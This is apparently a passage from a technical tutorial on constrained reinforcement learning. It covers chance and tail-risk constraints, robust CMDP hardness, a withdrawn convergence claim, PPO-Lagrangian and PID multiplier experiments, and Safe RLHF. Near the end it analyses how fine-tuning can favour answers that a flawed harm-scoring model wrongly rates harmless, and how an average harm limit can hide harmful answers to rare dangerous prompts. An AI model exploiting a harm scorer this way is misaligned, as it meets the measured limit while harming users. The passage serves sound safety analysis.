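### Expected cost and the cost of one run

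A policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of its runs and nothing in the others has an expected cost of 10, the same as a policy that costs 10 in every run, so both satisfy a limit of 10 on expected cost. The limit does restrict rare events a little. If costs are never negative and average at most 10, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1% of runs can cost 1,000 or more, and the first policy reaches this bound.

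For some systems, the average is the right quantity to constrain. Lu and colleagues give the example of a wireless network whose controller maximises throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target. An average is less suitable when violating the constraint means a crash or an injury.

A designer who cares about rare high-cost runs can instead use a chance constraint, which limits their probability. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, this constraint fits into an ordinary CMDP. The designer adds the step number and the cost so far to the state, and assigns a new cost of 1 at the end of any run whose total exceeds, say, 100. The expected value of the new cost is the probability of exceeding that total, so the tabular finite-time theorems apply to the enlarged problem. If a theorem requires discounting, the designer must multiply the probability limit by the discount weight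 of the last step, which is 0.0066 for γ = 0.99 and H = 500. The Slater margin ξ shrinks by the same factor, which makes every bound that contains 1/ξ much larger.

Tail-risk constraints can be handled in a similar way. The conditional value at risk at 1% is the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. It is 1,000 for the first policy above and 10 for the second. For a total cost C it equals

min over z of { z + E[ (C − z)₊ ] / 0.01 }

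For a fixed z, the expression in braces is a constant plus an expected cost in the enlarged state space. The designer can therefore solve one constrained problem for each z on a grid and keep the best policy. If a policy meets the limit for some z, it also meets the limit for the minimum over z.

The bounds are harder to apply to state-wise constraints, such as "never enter this area", which require the expected number of entries to be zero. No policy can go below zero, so the margin ξ is zero and the NPG-PD theorem does not apply. CRPO's theorem requires no margin, but it allows a violation of up to η. A softmax policy also gives every action a positive probability, so if some action leads into the area, the policy will eventually enter it. If the designer knows which actions are dangerous, removing them is simpler and safer than penalising them.

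### Late harms and starting states

Discounting gives little weight to harms that come late. At γ = 0.99, a discounted cost limit of 1 permits a single cost of about 150 at step 500. A robot that slowly wears out a joint could satisfy the constraint and still break down on most days.

A policy can satisfy the constraint on average over starting states and still fall short of it from some of them. Suppose half of all runs start in state x and half in state y, and the agent stays where it starts. Both states offer the two actions of the one-state example, except that action A earns only 0.5 in x. With γ = 0.9 and b = 5, the optimal policy always picks B in x and A in y. Runs from x have a utility of 10 and runs from y have a utility of 0, so the average is exactly 5. This happens even though the coverage assumption holds, since both states have positive probability under ρ.

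The optimal policy also changes with ρ. If 75% of runs start in y after deployment, the policy above has an average utility of only 2.5. The best policy for this new distribution picks A in y with probability 2/3. If every run starts in y, the best probability is 1/2.

This dependence also rules out ordinary dynamic programming, which relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1996 result by Haviv that constraints can violate this principle. An agent in y that had to reach a utility of 5 from there would no longer pick A every time.

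The designer can instead impose a separate limit for each starting state. In the example, the policy then picks each action half the time in both states, and the average reward falls from 5 to 3.75. Separate limits work for a few known starting states, but not for a robot that may start anywhere.

### When the environment changes

Small errors in a simulator can add up over a long run. Suppose a simulated robot earns a utility of 1 at every step and never falls, so that V_g = 100 at γ = 0.99. If the real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing afterwards, its V_g is about 50. A policy that meets a required minimum of 90 in the simulator would then miss it by about 40 in reality, and more training in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

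RRPO and RNPG address robust constrained MDPs, in which a policy's reward and utility are both measured under the worst model in a set of plausible ones.

The ordinary duality argument does not apply when the model is uncertain, because it relies on a single occupancy measure. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues point out that the worst model for the reward can differ from the worst model for the utility. The Lagrangian then adds values from two different environments, and no single occupancy measure describes the sum. They also construct a two-model problem in which a policy gradient on the Lagrangian gets stuck at a suboptimal policy even with the correct multiplier. One action improves the objective under its worst model but worsens the constraint value under the other, so the two gradients cancel.

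#### A withdrawn guarantee

Their proposed remedy was the epigraph form, which replaces the sum by a maximum. For a target cost y, the method minimises

max { worst-case cost − y, worst-case constraint violation }

and it searches for the smallest y at which this maximum can be brought down to zero. As in RNPG, each step improves the larger term, so the method never adds the two gradients. The paper claimed that the method finds a policy with errors of at most ε after about 1/ε⁴ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

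An erratum states that this main result is incorrect. The proof treated a choice between several gradients as equivalent to a choice among all their averages. This fails even in one dimension. If y is either −1 or 1, then for each y there is an x between −1 and 1 that makes xy equal to 1. But if y can also be 0, their average, then no x makes xy positive when y is 0. Similarly, each of two worst-case models may allow some change that improves the policy, while no single change improves it under both.

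Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample with three states, two actions, two models and an initial distribution that covers every state. Always picking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always picking the first. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent with small steps stays near it. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also constructs a robust problem with a suboptimal local minimum.

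Better algorithms cannot fully remove this obstacle. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any feasible policy exists. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all instances of either problem. Both results hold even for rectangular uncertainty, where the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Deciding feasibility is hard in this setting only when there are several constraints. With one constraint, the designer can minimise its worst-case cost by dynamic programming and compare the result with the limit.

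Gradient methods are still safe to use in some robust problems. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show that there are no bad local minima if every policy has a unique worst-case model, or if one set of Q values is the worst for all actions at once. The number of updates is then of order 1/ε⁴, with a factor of (1−γ)^(−18).

#### The rates claimed for robust mirror descent

Bossens and Nitanda claim fast rates for several robust constraints. They state a rate of 1/T for the worst-case Lagrangian, an exponential rate with entropy regularisation, and a rate of T^(−1/3) when the algorithm estimates values from samples. The last rate applies to the reward and constraint as well as the Lagrangian.

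These claims are hard to reconcile with the hardness result, even though Bossens and Nitanda assume a convex uncertainty set and the hardness proof uses finite ones. Replacing a finite rectangular set with its convex hull does not change any worst-case value. For problems with several constraints, the rates can therefore hold in general only if their constants can grow faster than any polynomial, or if P = NP.

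The proof of the 1/T rate does not rule out such constants. It uses a lemma that any policy can be treated as the k-th point of some gradient run with a fixed model and multiplier, then applies the unconstrained 1/k bound to that hypothetical run. The bound contains a factor that depends on how small the probability of an optimal action becomes along the run. Each k has its own hypothetical run, and the proof does not bound this factor as k grows. Without such a bound, the argument would apply equally to a policy that never changes.

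Their version of the Slater condition is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't require any one policy to be feasible for every model. Suppose the environment first incurs one unit of cost 2 with probability q, and one unit of cost 1 otherwise. Without knowing which occurred, the agent then chooses which cost to incur one more unit of. Each cost has a limit of 1.1. For any known q, choosing cost 1 with probability q keeps both expected totals at 1. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that chooses cost 1 with probability p faces worst-case expected totals of 1 + p and 2 − p, at least one of which is 1.5 or more.

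### A wrong cost function

Every theorem takes the utility function as given, so the guarantees apply to the recorded utility even if it is wrong. Suppose we add a third action C to the one-state example, with reward 1 and true utility 0, but a faulty sensor records its utility as 1. The optimal policy for the recorded problem always picks C. Its total reward and recorded utility are both 10, and its optimality gap and constraint error are both zero, but its true utility is 0. Longer training makes this worse because the algorithm learns to pick C more reliably.

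If the designer can bound the error in the recorded utility, a stricter limit can compensate for it. When the recorded utility exceeds the true utility by at most e per step, the recorded V_g exceeds the true V_g by at most e/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 per step requires raising the limit by 5. A stricter limit does not help with harms that nobody thought to include in the utility function.

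### The algorithms in use

Practitioners rarely run the methods that the theorems analyse. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian as a standard baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of data and stops rewarding changes in an action's probability beyond a set ratio, often 20%. PPO-Lagrangian combines this clipped objective with a learned multiplier. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the widely used software library OmniSafe, turning PPO or TRPO into the constrained version takes only two extra steps.

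The table compares the NPG-PD theorem with the PPO-Lagrangian settings used in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025).

| | NPG-PD theorem | PPO-Lagrangian in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One parameter per state-action pair | Neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units |
| Advantages | Exact in every state | Estimated by a second network from 20,000 steps per round |
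| Policy update | One natural gradient step | 20 update iterations per round with clipping |
| Multiplier step | Proportional to 1/√T | Fixed at 0.035 |
| Length of training | Any T | 35 million steps, or 1,750 rounds |

Even if the theorem applied, its bound after 1,750 updates at γ = 0.99 would be far above the largest possible gap. The differences in the table matter more than the constant. The proof uses the exact multiplicative form of the NPG step to make the divergences telescope, and a clipped update on a shared network does not have this form.

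Xu and colleagues' CRPO result implies similar results for TRPO, as they argue, but only if TRPO's steps also shrink as the theorem requires. TRPO normally keeps the permitted change per update fixed, and CRPO with large fixed steps can alternate forever between two bad policies.

In practice, the learned multiplier may not estimate λ^⋆. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient before weighting it by λ. With exact gradients, the weighted cost gradient can then cancel the reward gradient only at λ = 1, whatever the true λ^⋆ is. This rescaling makes tuning easier across tasks with different units, but the theoretical bounds on λ^⋆ do not apply to the resulting multiplier.

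Engineers also often switch off a policy's randomness at deployment. In the one-state example the guarantee then fails, because the optimal policy must randomise. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) covers the continuous case, where training adds noise to a deterministic policy's actions or parameters. It proves that, under certain conditions, the final policy with its noise switched off converges to the best feasible deterministic policy. The result covers several constraints and continuous states and actions, so it is closer to robotics than the tabular theorems are. However, it assumes a form of gradient domination, which a designer cannot easily check for a neural network. Montenegro and colleagues report that an earlier method that learns deterministic policies directly has a sample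 bound of order 1/ε¹⁸.

### Experiments with learned multipliers

The oscillation that theory predicts for primal-dual methods also appears in practice. Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks released in 2019, made PPO-Lagrangian a common baseline. A year later, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reported that the multiplier's oscillations and overshoot caused violations during training. They treated the multiplier as a controller. The usual update reacts only to the accumulated violation, which engineers call integral control. Their PID method adds a proportional term for the present violation and a derivative term for its rate of change:

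λ = K_P · (present violation) + K_I · (accumulated violation) + K_D · (recent increase)

Stooke and colleagues reported better performance on Safety Gym and less sensitivity to the settings, but their method still has three gains to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, warns that the multiplier oscillates if K_P is too large and responds too slowly if it is too small. The plain update has similar problems. OmniSafe warns that a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, and small ones to violations.

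Spoor and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. The first version of their study used four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, and the March 2026 version added four tasks in which a simulated robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They also compared the best fixed multiplier with the plain update and a PID update at two cost limits. With ten random seeds for each setting, the experiments took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

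The best fixed multiplier varied widely between tasks and cost limits, and the results also varied between seeds. On the four speed tasks with a limit of 25, the fixed multipliers that should have met the limit produced policies with average costs between 0.5 and 6.3, which were much more cautious than necessary. The two automatic methods came closer to the limit, with average costs between 16.8 and 29.8, but three of their eight averages were above it.

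An average cost below the limit did not guarantee that individual costs stayed below it either. On the simulated cheetah, one automatic method had an average cost of 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3. Costs that all lie between 0 and the limit of 25 cannot vary that much, so some must have exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the spread across seeds, and they ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits.

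On two of the navigation tasks, the plain update earned more than training with the best fixed multiplier. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the different path that learning takes. In theory, no feasible policy can beat an optimal one, so training with the fixed multiplier must have stopped at a suboptimal policy. A duality argument cannot account for this effect of the training path.

Neither automatic method was consistently better. The PID update reduced oscillation in the first version of the study but needed careful tuning. The later version used a single setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. PMD-PD's weight λ_k + βh_k has the same form as this setting, since it adds the present shortfall to the accumulated one with equal gains. The correction that improves the theoretical rate from 1/√T to nearly 1/T therefore brought no consistent benefit with deep networks,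 although other gains might have worked better.

### Language models with a separate harm cost

Developers can use the same approach to train a language model to be helpful while limiting harm. Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, fits one scoring model to human judgements of helpfulness and another to judgements of harm. It then fine-tunes the language model by PPO with a learned multiplier, raising the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

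In CMDP terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and ρ is the distribution of prompts. The tabular theorems require exact advantages in every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so a developer has to use function approximation and accept the error floor that comes with it.

The average over ρ is a particular concern. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for something dangerous, and the model gives harmful answers to all of these and to no others. With a cost of 1 per harmful answer, the average cost is 0.001, which may be well within the limit. If malicious users raise the share of dangerous prompts to 10% after deployment, the average rises to 0.1 even though the model has not changed. The developer could set a separate limit for each category of dangerous prompt,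 but would have to know the categories first.

The harm score comes from a learned model, which can be wrong just as a faulty sensor can. Training favours helpful answers that this model wrongly rates as harmless. A convergence theorem can at most show that the language model meets the limit on the score, not on actual harm.

One feature of this setting does suit the theory. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If a whole answer counts as one action and the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight τ, the best response to a multiplier λ is

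π(answer | prompt) ∝ π₀(answer | prompt) exp( (r − λc) / τ )

where r is the helpfulness score and c the harm score. This response is unique, just as with an entropy bonus, so the right multiplier again identifies a single policy. The dual descent argument then applies in principle, but it requires nearly exact best responses, and PPO on a neural network comes with no such assurance. The formula also gives every answer that was possible before training a positive probability afterwards. With λ/τ = 10, one unit of harm makes an answer about 22,000 times less likely relative to an equally helpful harmless one, but a user who can ask millions of times may still get it.

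### What loose bounds are still good for

A bound can be useful without being numerically tight, because a proof can rule out an explanation for failure. If a tabular NPG-PD run ends at an infeasible policy, for example, the theorem shows that bad local optima are not to blame, since the average over the run converges to the global optimum. The engineer can then look at the multiplier's oscillation, the step sizes or the value estimates. For robust problems with several constraints, however, the engineer can't rule out bad local optima, because the hardness result implies that a gradient method may be stuck permanently.

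The proofs also suggest changes to an algorithm. They explain why a multiplier that reacts only to past violations overshoots, and why regularisation or a proportional term can damp the oscillations. These changes may not help with deep networks, as the mixed results for PID control show, so they need testing, but they are a better starting point than an unguided search over settings.

Direct testing gives much stronger evidence about the safety of a particular policy than the bounds do. In the one-state example, every run has a total utility between 0 and 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test runs show with 95% confidence that a fixed policy's expected utility is at most 0.1 below the measured average. This holds however the policy was trained, and whether it is a neural network or a table. Similarly, about 3,000 independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence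 that the failure probability is below 0.1%. Both figures assume that the test runs have the same environment and starting distribution as the deployed system.

Testing does not show how much reward the policy gives up, because V_r^⋆ is unknown. By duality, D(λ) is an upper bound on V_r^⋆ for every λ, so solving one unconstrained problem at the learned multiplier and subtracting the policy's measured reward from its value bounds the optimality gap. With a neural network, the solver may stop short of the maximum and return too low a value for D(λ), so the calculation can understate the gap.
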